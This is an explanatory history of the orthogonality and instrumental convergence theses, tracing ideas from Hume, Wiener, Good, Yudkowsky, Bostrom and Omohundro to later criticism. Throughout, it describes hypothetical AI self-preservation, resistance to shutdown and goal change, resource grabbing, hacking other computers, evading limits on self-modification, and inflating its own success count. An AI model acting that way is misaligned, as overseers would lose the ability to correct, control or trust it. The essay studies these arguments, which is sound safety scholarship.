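# The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses: origins, early development and criticism

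## What do the two theses claim?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any ultimate goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different ultimate goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Both apply in principle to any agent, including humans, but the people who developed them had future AI in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and much of the early case that advanced AI could be dangerous rests on them.

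### Agents and their goals

An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions for the sake of some result, whether a person, an animal or a machine. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He added that he did not care what the goal was or how the system was built. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong offered a rough test for whether a machine has a goal, which is whether it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Neither Omohundro's definition nor Armstrong's test requires the agent to feel anything.

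Suppose a student works a weekend job to pay her tuition, and pays tuition because she wants to become a nurse. If she wants the nursing career for its own sake, it is her final goal. Earning money and paying tuition are instrumental goals, which she pursues only because they help her become a nurse. If a scholarship covered her fees, she would have no reason to keep the job unless she needed the money for something else. She would still want to be a nurse if she lost the job, and would look for the money elsewhere.

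AISafety.info's introductory article *What is instrumental convergence?* gives the example of people who want many different things but often end up pursuing money or a college education. The instrumental convergence thesis extends this pattern from people to agents in general.

The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Many people, for example, value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial agent need not, but that it could still have a reason to survive if its future existence would help it achieve something it did value.

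Some writers say "terminal goal" or "end goal" instead of "final goal". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's early terms were "supergoal" and "subgoal", and in *Creating Friendly AI* a subgoal is desirable only because it leads to the supergoal.

### What "intelligence" means here

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which an intelligent person may be quick, learned, perceptive or wise. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses a similar definition by Legg and Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Armstrong thought "efficiency" would be a better word but kept "intelligence". Under either definition, the student's intelligence depends on how good she is at finding the job, the loan and the course that will get her into nursing,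 and not on whether nursing is a good thing to want.

These authors chose the narrow sense because they wanted to work out what a powerful machine would do. Skill at finding means lets an agent change the world, whatever one thinks of its ends. Everitt and colleagues observe that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in the same surroundings, the more intelligent one will typically succeed and the other fail. Bostrom knew that some philosophers use "rationality" in a more demanding sense, for example by requiring that a rational agent's ends be reasonable. He took no side, since a system could fail that requirement and still have great influence on the world. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy. The machine could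 still build them even if one defined "intelligent" so that it did not qualify.

The narrow sense makes the orthogonality thesis sound close to a truism, because skill at finding means looks like something that could serve any end, and Armstrong conceded that some readers would find the thesis too evident to need a defence. But most of the serious disagreement about orthogonality is about whether a system that becomes extremely good at finding means must also pick up particular ends along the way, which is a factual question that no definition settles.

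A superintelligence is an agent at the far end of this scale. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined it as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from doing original science to dealing with people, and in "general wisdom" as well. The chess computer Deep Blue does not count, because it was good only at chess. Bostrom cannot have meant "general wisdom" to include good values, since the same paper describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture paperclips.

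### Scores and probabilities

Writers on both theses often describe an agent using a utility function, a concept from economics. The function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

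Suppose such an agent runs a machine that makes paperclips, and the agent's score is the number of paperclips made that day. The machine makes 1,000 on a good day and 100 on a bad day. The agent can start the machine at once, with a 50% chance of a good day, or service it first, which raises the chance to 80%.

- Start at once: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550
- Service first: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820

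Servicing the machine earns the agent no score in itself. The agent does it only because it leads to more paperclips, so servicing is an instrumental goal in the sense above.

If the machine makes pins instead and the agent's score counts pins, every number stays the same, and so does the choice. The agent can take on a new final goal without changing how it reasons, which is the idea behind orthogonality. Servicing the machine is the better choice under both goals, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. A means that helps with many goals may not help with all of them, however. If the agent instead loses a point for every paperclip made, servicing the machine gives a total of −820 and not servicing it gives −550, so the agent leaves it unserviced.

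Real agents seldom fit the expected-utility model neatly. Armstrong noted that if programmers write the utility function into an AI as a separate part, the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of that AI, because they could replace the function with any other. He also noted that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no such separate part. The expected-utility maximiser is therefore the easiest case for both theses, and an argument that works for it may need more support to apply to other agents.

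### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of both theses is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The example is useful partly because the goal is so pointless. Many people first assume that anything so intelligent would notice this and turn to art or human happiness instead.

The orthogonality thesis denies that an intelligent agent must have any particular kind of final goal. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. He allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. The paperclip maximiser is very intelligent and has an unusual goal. Arbital illustrates why such a mind might be possible with a thought experiment in which aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no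 special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, searching for plans that produce more, and remembering to grow food in the meantime. These are factual questions, and the answers do not depend on anyone's reason for asking. A mind that could answer them equally well, and that acted on the answers without any payment, would be a paperclip maximiser.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist, not about whether anyone would build it, on purpose or by accident. Bostrom did think that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare, but the thesis does not depend on that engineering claim.

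The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what the machine would do once it existed. If someone switches it off, it makes no more paperclips, so it has a reason to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the same argument for a machine whose goal is to play good chess. If engineers change the paperclip maximiser's goal to making staples, there will be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Better reasoning and better technology would let it make more paperclips from the same materials. More metal, energy, land and computing power would let it make more still.

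People might switch the machine off or change its goal, and they live on and use resources it could turn into paperclips. In Bostrom's 2003 version, the superintelligence converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It hates no one, but people matter to its goal only insofar as they affect the number of paperclips.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls such tendencies "drives", which it defines as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge that tugs at the will. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, though nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

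Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. A paperclip maximiser with little power, confined to one factory, might make the most paperclips by being an excellent factory manager and pleasing its owners. Bostrom worried that if the machine came to expect more paperclips from getting rid of people than from cooperating with them, its behaviour would change at once, with no change in its goal.

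### Why neither claim is enough alone

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how the resulting agents would treat others. Someone could therefore accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and remain quite unworried, imagining that it would make paperclips forever without interfering with anyone.

Someone else could accept only the instrumental convergence thesis, and believe that every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to care about human welfare. That person should find convergence reassuring, because a superintelligence devoted to human welfare would also have reason to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal, and people would be better off for it. Bostrom argued along these lines in 2003, writing that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will not deliberately rid itself of its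 friendliness, since doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. The same reasoning is alarming when applied to a paperclip maximiser. The instrumental convergence thesis does not establish whether a superintelligence's final goal will be good or bad.

Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent's final goal will be good. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to think that a bad or merely silly goal would affect others if the agent were powerful enough.

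Even together, the two theses do not imply that any of this will happen. Orthogonality allows for a superintelligence with exactly the goals its makers hoped for. Arbital lists two main consequences of the thesis, that it is possible to build a "nice" AI and that if the builders make a mistake, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice anyway. Armstrong similarly concluded that AI designers have to work at giving a system the goals they value, because high intelligence will not produce those goals by itself.

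### Names and dates

- 2001: Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes how one might design a benevolent AI, and analyses how AI and human psychology are likely to differ.
- 2003: Bostrom publishes the paper on ethical issues that contains the paperclip-making superintelligence.
- 2007–08: Omohundro, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, and then in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources.
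- 2012: Bostrom names and states both theses in *The Superintelligent Will*.
- 2013: Armstrong publishes a defence of a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* presents both theses to a wide readership.

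## Who held these ideas before they had names?

The idea behind the orthogonality thesis is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone cannot give anyone a goal. In his view, we use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. Neither kind of knowledge moves a person who does not already want something. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he already wants to settle a debt.

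Hume thought people were right to call a desire unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or if the person chose means that would not work. Otherwise, he wrote, it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Hume was writing about people, not artificial minds. He believed that people naturally sympathize with one another, and he traced their morality to feelings of this kind. If he was right, a machine would not become moral just by reasoning well, and its makers would have to supply a substitute for sympathy. Later writers on AI drew that conclusion, though Bostrom took care not to make the orthogonality thesis depend on Hume's theory.

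### Machines with the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a related worry about computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He expected some machines to act too fast for people to step in, and warned that people using them "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning leave out something the country cares about, the machine may choose a strategy that counts as a win under those rules but ruins the country.

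Wiener's machine pursues the purpose it has, whatever its makers meant, and is neither malicious nor superintelligent. In his account, people fail to interfere because they are too slow. He did not argue that the machine would have a reason to stop them.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines might far outstrip people. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

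Whether the machine would be docile depends on its goals, and Good did not work those out. Bostrom used almost the same phrase as Good in his 2003 paper on ethical issues, writing that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". He left out Good's proviso about docility but discussed the machine's motives at length elsewhere in the paper.

### Did Minsky invent the Riemann hypothesis example?

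In a well-known thought experiment, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to help with the work, killing everyone. The harm comes entirely from how the AI pursues a harmless goal.

Writers usually credit Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with the example of a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis that might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The evidence is a sentence in the 2003 edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that Minsky "once suggested" the idea but give no date or occasion.

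The example was already circulating by then. In June 2001, Yudkowsky discussed "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in *Creating Friendly AI* as a version of one of the failures people most often asked about, without crediting anyone. Minsky is probably the source, since Russell and Norvig were well placed to know what he had said. But the evidence is second-hand and does not show whether he thought of the example before 2001.

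### Yudkowsky's early view

Yudkowsky became one of the best-known defenders of the idea behind orthogonality, but he began by believing the opposite. An email of 7 September, *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Den Otter, 1998), quoted him as "still sure that the Powers will be ethical", where "the Powers" meant superintelligences. However, he no longer assumed that ethical superintelligences would leave people alive. He thought they might take people apart "for spare atoms" simply because it was efficient, even if people were no threat to them. So by 1998 he accepted what later became a standard example of instrumental convergence, while still rejecting orthogonality.

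Ten years later, in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained how he had come to this view. He recalled someone telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was plainly false, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". Understanding some moral problems does take intelligence, but someone who understands them will not necessarily care about the answer.

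He also had a more formal argument, dating from 1997, that building a superintelligence must be right. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it roughly as follows:

1. Life may have no meaning, in which case every outcome is worth zero.
2. That possibility cannot favour one action over another, so people should act as if life has a meaning, even if they do not know what it is.
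3. People have argued about the meaning of life for a very long time without settling it, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
4. If someone objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, then either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right and building the machine is no worse than anything else.

The arithmetic behind the second step is correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that life has no meaning. The expected value of any action is then 0.9 × 0 plus 0.1 × whatever the action is worth if life does have meaning. Only the second term can differ between actions. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that the same holds if every outcome is worth 100, rather than 0, when life has no meaning.

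The fourth step fails because it assumes that a superintelligence would do whatever it discovered to be right. Yudkowsky had made this assumption without noticing it. He wrote that he had imagined "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it.

He had already encountered the objection, familiar from Hume, that an "ought" can be derived only from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing comes from some other real thing. He concluded that morality, like consciousness and existence, was too hard a problem for humans to solve, which gave him another reason to want a superintelligence.

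### How he changed his mind

A summary of Yudkowsky's post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, published on 24 September 2008, describes how he began to consider "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, as a contingency plan. This let him question his old theory of morality little by little.

The next day, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the final break to the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that steered events towards an outcome without any thought, and this third example helped him see what all three had in common.

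He now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, together with a utility function. With a suitable function, such a system could steer the future anywhere, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He also concluded that the AI he had planned in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with tools useful for almost any goal, such as computers and stored energy. It would have had no goal of its own, so the computers would have had no programs to run and the energy would have had no use.

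These are memories, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. One commenter thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier. But documents from the time support the outline. The 1998 email shows the original belief, and Yudkowsky (2004) already said, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

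A commenter called Roko objected to the new view, arguing that some minds, including his own, are not optimisation processes of this kind. He also said he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become such processes. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans were expected-utility maximisers either, but that the insight still stood. His reply does not answer Roko's point about self-modification. That point matters because a mind with no separate utility function has no obvious place to put a different one.

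### What *Creating Friendly AI* says about convergent subgoals

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* while his views were still changing. Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The draft's table of contents already included a section called "Convergent subgoals", six years before Omohundro's first paper on the subject.

The section claims that convergent subgoals will appear in an AI even if nobody designs them in. The most obvious one is becoming more effective, which Yudkowsky saw as a special case of wanting the future to contain an effective agent that shares the AI's goals. A typical AI would not care whether it was that agent. Another AI with the same goals, arriving from the star Aldebaran, would do just as well. Staying in existence is merely a simple way to make sure that some agent has those goals. Unlike a human who fears death, the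 AI would not object to being replaced by an equally good successor.

Yudkowsky also listed exceptions. An AI whose final goal is to end its own existence will not try to survive. Survival also stops being useful once an AI has achieved a goal that nothing can undo. In a footnote, he wrote that such an AI might then go quiet, carry on with some leftover subgoal, or act at random, which he compared to an epileptic fit. He also suspected that someone could prove that any particular final goal has some subgoals that are not convergent.

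He then sorted convergent subgoals by whether designers should welcome them:

- **To work with:** self-enhancement, curiosity, and something that does the job of a human sense of beauty.
- **To avoid:** preserving the current final goal, and turning human bodies into computing hardware.

Goal preservation is on the second list because he wanted an AI that could improve on its makers' moral ideas. An AI that protected its first goal would also protect any mistakes in it.

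Converting human bodies follows from a more general subgoal of turning all the matter in the solar system into computers or machinery. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might gain very little by using up the last of that matter, but it would still do so if its goals gave no weight to what was already there.

Even so, he wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He argued that an AI has no reason to pursue a subgoal that would defeat the final goal it is meant to serve. By the same reasoning, if the AI in the Riemann hypothesis example has the final goal of helping people, and is working on the proof because somebody asked, it could destroy the solar system only by mistake. Yudkowsky thought that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see that this was unfriendly. He also expected smaller mistakes to show up in the laboratory first.

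The outcome is different if the proof is the AI's only final goal. A person who asks for a proof also wants someone to report it to, and does not want it badly enough to kill everyone. Making the request the machine's final goal leaves out both of these preferences, and Yudkowsky thought only someone extremely reckless would do it.

His reassurance therefore depends on the designers getting the final goal right. He accepted this, and gave the conversion of the solar system as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is friendly. He was much more confident than later writers that careful designers would succeed.

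He even used the word "orthogonal", though to make a narrower point. People often asked him whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than friendliness and adopt it as its final goal. He replied that he could not see why a measure of how interesting something is would not be "entirely orthogonal" to the measure of how desirable it is.

### Would a top goal stay the same?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, doubted that anyone could settle the question of goal stability by argument. He and Yudkowsky discussed it in May 2002 on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. Goertzel pointed out that complex systems are very hard to predict from first principles. People had once made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems, until the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that the weather is partly chaotic. Goertzel expected the real study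 of goal stability to begin only when researchers had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that a self-improving mind differs from the weather because it makes choices, and that anyone who sees only random drift will miss the other forces at work. If the designers succeed, he wrote, an observer will see a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself. But this describes success without giving a reason to expect it, and it does not refute Goertzel's point that people's intuitions about such systems are likely to be wrong.

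Bostrom gave a clearer reason to expect stability in his 2003 paper, where he argued that a friendly superintelligence would not choose to give up its friendliness. He limited this argument to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. He thought it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no single top goal. He advised building superintelligence with an explicit goal so that the argument would apply to it. The argument does not refute Goertzel, who was asking how a complicated self-modifying system would behave in practice.

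The same paper comes close to stating orthogonality. Bostrom wrote that, to the extent that reasoning can answer moral questions, a superintelligence could answer them better than humans. He also wrote that its designers would choose its original motivations, and thought it "perfectly possible" for its only goal to be something arbitrary. A superintelligence could thus be very good at ethics without having ethical goals, a possibility Yudkowsky had denied in 1997.

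### Who first used paperclips?

The earliest dated example is from 11 March 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote about an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. He mentioned it in passing and did not present it as a new idea. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and the paper was on his website by 5 August.

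Yudkowsky therefore mentioned the paperclips in public more than four months before Bostrom did. Bostrom may still have thought of them first, because he must have written the paper some time before the conference. He cited Yudkowsky on other matters but gave no source for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have found one.

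The LessWrong wiki's entry *paperclip maximizer* once traced the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, but an edit credited Yudkowsky's mailing-list post instead. If they did discuss it in person, the written record may never show whose idea it was.

The two men also used the example differently. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the AI's goal. According to the wiki entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a failure in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans.

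People soon used the paperclip example to argue about what a machine would do if it understood its goal better. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message on the SL4 list apparently from February 2004, one participant suggests that a paperclip-making AI might think about what paperclips are for and then switch to plastic, or to report covers, or give up on paper altogether. The other replies, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" In other words, the AI could know exactly why people want paperclips and still aim only to produce them.

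### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of his mature view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He warned against assuming that an AI will have human motives. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well because human brains have much the same design, but it gives no reason to expect the same motives in a machine.

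Yudkowsky used the covers of old science-fiction magazines as an illustration, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find a human woman attractive. People who expect a machine to resent its makers, or to feel grateful to them, may be making the same mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Human minds occupy a tiny circle in one corner, and the rest is open to minds that humans would find very strange. "Artificial intelligence" refers to almost all of this map, so a claim about what every AI would want is hard to defend.

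The map of possible minds supports orthogonality as a claim about which minds could exist, but it does not show which ones people are likely to build. AI developers do not pick designs at random, and they might mostly aim for humanlike minds. The size of the map also does not prove that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings moral motivation could accept that the range of possible minds is large and still deny that it includes a very intelligent mind with a foolish goal.

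In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warned against inferring what an AI will do just from what it could do, a mistake he called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the AI might not want to make any. He applied the point to fears as well as hopes, arguing that the ability to wipe out humanity or cure diseases does not show that a superintelligence will do either.

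To argue that AI was dangerous, Yudkowsky therefore needed a motive that did not depend on human feelings such as hatred. He pointed out that an AI that neither hated nor loved people could still be a danger to them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He had described people as "spare atoms" in 1998, when he still believed that the machines taking them apart would be ethical.

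### What was still missing in 2008

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both written that a superintelligence could have a goal humans would find pointless, but neither had said exactly which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, or what the exceptions are. Their arguments would not have persuaded a philosopher who believes that a fully rational agent must be moved by moral truths. Yudkowsky's posts explain why he stopped believing something similar, but a defence of orthogonality would have to work for readers who still believed it.

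The instrumental convergence thesis was more developed. *Creating Friendly AI* had covered the subgoals of survival, self-improvement, goal preservation and the use of all available matter, along with several exceptions. But it gave them only a few pages in a nearly book-length work, and did not treat them as a serious problem in their own right. It also did not argue for each subgoal separately and in detail, starting from an ordinary machine with a modest task. Omohundro set out to do this in 2007 and 2008.

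## How did Omohundro argue that a chess robot would resist being switched off?

Stephen Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could understand and rewrite its own program. He wanted to know how such a system would behave after it had changed itself many times. His favourite example was a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. Like the paperclip maximiser, it would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even if its programmers had never given it the goal of surviving.

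Omohundro also made a far more ambitious claim, that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would come to reason like an ideal economic agent, whatever its original design. He based this on a theorem from economics, and most of the criticism is about what that theorem can support.

### The 2007 and 2008 versions

Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. He said that any computation or physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). A rational AI turns these resources into expected utility. He expected such an AI to have four drives if more resources would help with its goal, whatever the goal was.

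The first is efficiency, or doing more with the same resources. Suppose an extra gigabyte of memory would help the chess robot win three more games a year if used to store opening moves, and five more if used to store endgames. The robot should shift memory from openings to endgames until the two gains are equal. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to everything from the size of a body's organs to which memories a system should keep.

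The second drive, self-preservation, covers the robot's goal as well as its body, so the robot might keep copies of its utility function in safe places. The third is resource acquisition. Most matter and energy are in space, so Omohundro joked that someone builds a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". The last drive is creativity, a search for new ways to increase utility, and he hoped it might lead AI systems to things like music and poetry. He feared that the other three drives alone would produce an AI that looked to humans like an obsessive, paranoid sociopath.

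In the 2007 paper, Omohundro assumed self-improvement and derived the four drives from it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he first argued that goal-seeking systems will want to improve themselves, and will then clarify their goals, express them as a utility function and protect that function. Self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency come after that. The 2008 abstract leaves creativity off the list, adds a drive to protect whatever the system uses to measure its own success, and mentions some unusual systems that would want to change their goals.

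### The steps of the argument

Omohundro went through the 2008 argument in a ten-minute talk at the University of Memphis. He began with the possibility that a system could change its own software or hardware. If the chess robot finds a faster way to search for good moves, it plays better in every later game. Few other actions bring benefits for so long, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself if it can.

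If designers tried to keep the robot away from its own code, Omohundro thought an intelligent system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even if they gave it a revulsion to editing its program, it could build a second program to run the improved version. He called preventing self-improvement hopeless, a stronger claim than his examples support. They show that a clever system could get around a narrowly worded ban, but a system might also have goals that give it reason not to.

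Self-modification is also risky for the robot. A small mistake could change its goal, and it would then spend its whole future on the wrong thing, judged by its current goal. It therefore has a reason to study its own workings before changing them. It also has a reason to state its goal clearly, since its programmers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated procedure, and later versions of the robot will need to know what to preserve. If the robot is meant to play both chess and checkers, it needs a utility function to set how much a win at one is worth compared with a win at the other.

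Omohundro then used the expected utility theorem, which dates back to work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. In his version, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility, using some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence. Otherwise it can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

Omohundro's simplest example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He imagined it driving in circles, wasting time and energy. To put the loss in money, suppose the agent starts in Memphis with $300 and will pay $10 each time to move to a city it prefers.

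| City | Reason for the move | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis | (start) | $300 |
| Chicago | Prefers Chicago to Memphis | $290 |
| New York | Prefers New York to Chicago | $280 |
| Memphis | Prefers Memphis to New York | $270 |

The agent is back where it began and $30 poorer, although it wanted to make every move. After ten rounds it has no money left. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. No utility function can represent this agent's preferences, because Memphis would need a higher score than New York, New York a higher score than Chicago, and Chicago a higher score than Memphis.

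Inconsistent beliefs can lose an agent money in a similar way. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that White will win a chess game and also a 60% chance that White will not. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if White wins, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if White doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 and will collect exactly $1.

People and animals get by with inconsistencies of this kind. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that are harming animals now. Omohundro once owned a car with a shiny bumper, and a male bird that mistook its reflection for a rival flew at the bumper for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI, however, could search its own design for mistakes that might harm it later. Omohundro expected it to remove them, provided this did not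 take too many resources, and so to come closer to being an expected-utility maximiser.

As with the paperclip maximiser, the argument is then that the AI would protect its utility function, protect itself and gather resources. To show the harm a changed goal could do, Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent whose goal an arsonist changes to burning books. He expected the chess robot to break into other computers if that got it more resources, because its goal of winning at chess gives no weight to the people who lose out.

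### When would an agent change its own goal?

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will preserve its utility function. All three arise because the function is physically stored in the machine.

- An agent's utility function might refer to itself. If its score is the length of time for which the stored function has the value zero, it does best by rewriting the function. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to want such a system.
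- The function might take up so much storage that the agent does better by deleting parts it never expects to use. He thought this unlikely too.
- An agent might do better against an opponent if it first commits itself to retaliate. He credited this case to Carl Shulman, who published his own paper on the drives in 2010.

The third exception involves deterring theft. Suppose a thief can take something worth 20 points to the chess robot, and the robot would lose another 30 points by punishing the thief. Punishment would only add to the robot's loss, so a thief who knows this has nothing to fear. The robot could therefore serve its original goal by rewriting its utility function to value revenge, because the thief may leave it alone if it can prove that it has made this change.

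Omohundro called all three "odd cases", but the third need not be rare if many AI systems deal with one another and can inspect each other's code. Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds similar cases. A very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. In each case the agent gives up part of its goal to save the rest. In Omohundro's account, then, agents strongly tend to preserve their goals, but whether they keep them intact depends on what others offer or threaten.

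An AI could also achieve a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres, which pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. His solution was to define the goal as winning actual games. A robot with that goal would gain nothing from a false count, and would have a reason to protect the count from tampering, because a wrong count could lead it into bad decisions.

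This is right if designers can define a goal in terms of the world, but the machine only receives signals about the world. A robot that cheats isn't necessarily safe either, because if it needs the number to stay high, it still has a reason to stop people from resetting it or cutting the power.

### Must a powerful AI maximise expected utility?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "others could exploit an agent that does not maximise expected utility" to "a powerful AI will maximise expected utility". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for this step and concludes that none of them proves what Omohundro needed. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's choices among certain outcomes and gambles fit the expected-utility model if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

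- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when that chance is low enough.

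The theorem is not about losing money. An argument from exploitation to expected utility has to show separately that breaking each of the theorem's conditions exposes an agent to a loss. The Memphis example shows this only for circular preferences. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity altogether in his 2007 paper.

Thornley objects most strongly to completeness. He imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. It may well not, in which case she has what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose she holds the egg and a dollar. She might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley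 argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy protects her from every money pump of this type and never requires her to act against a preference. She can therefore avoid such exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser.

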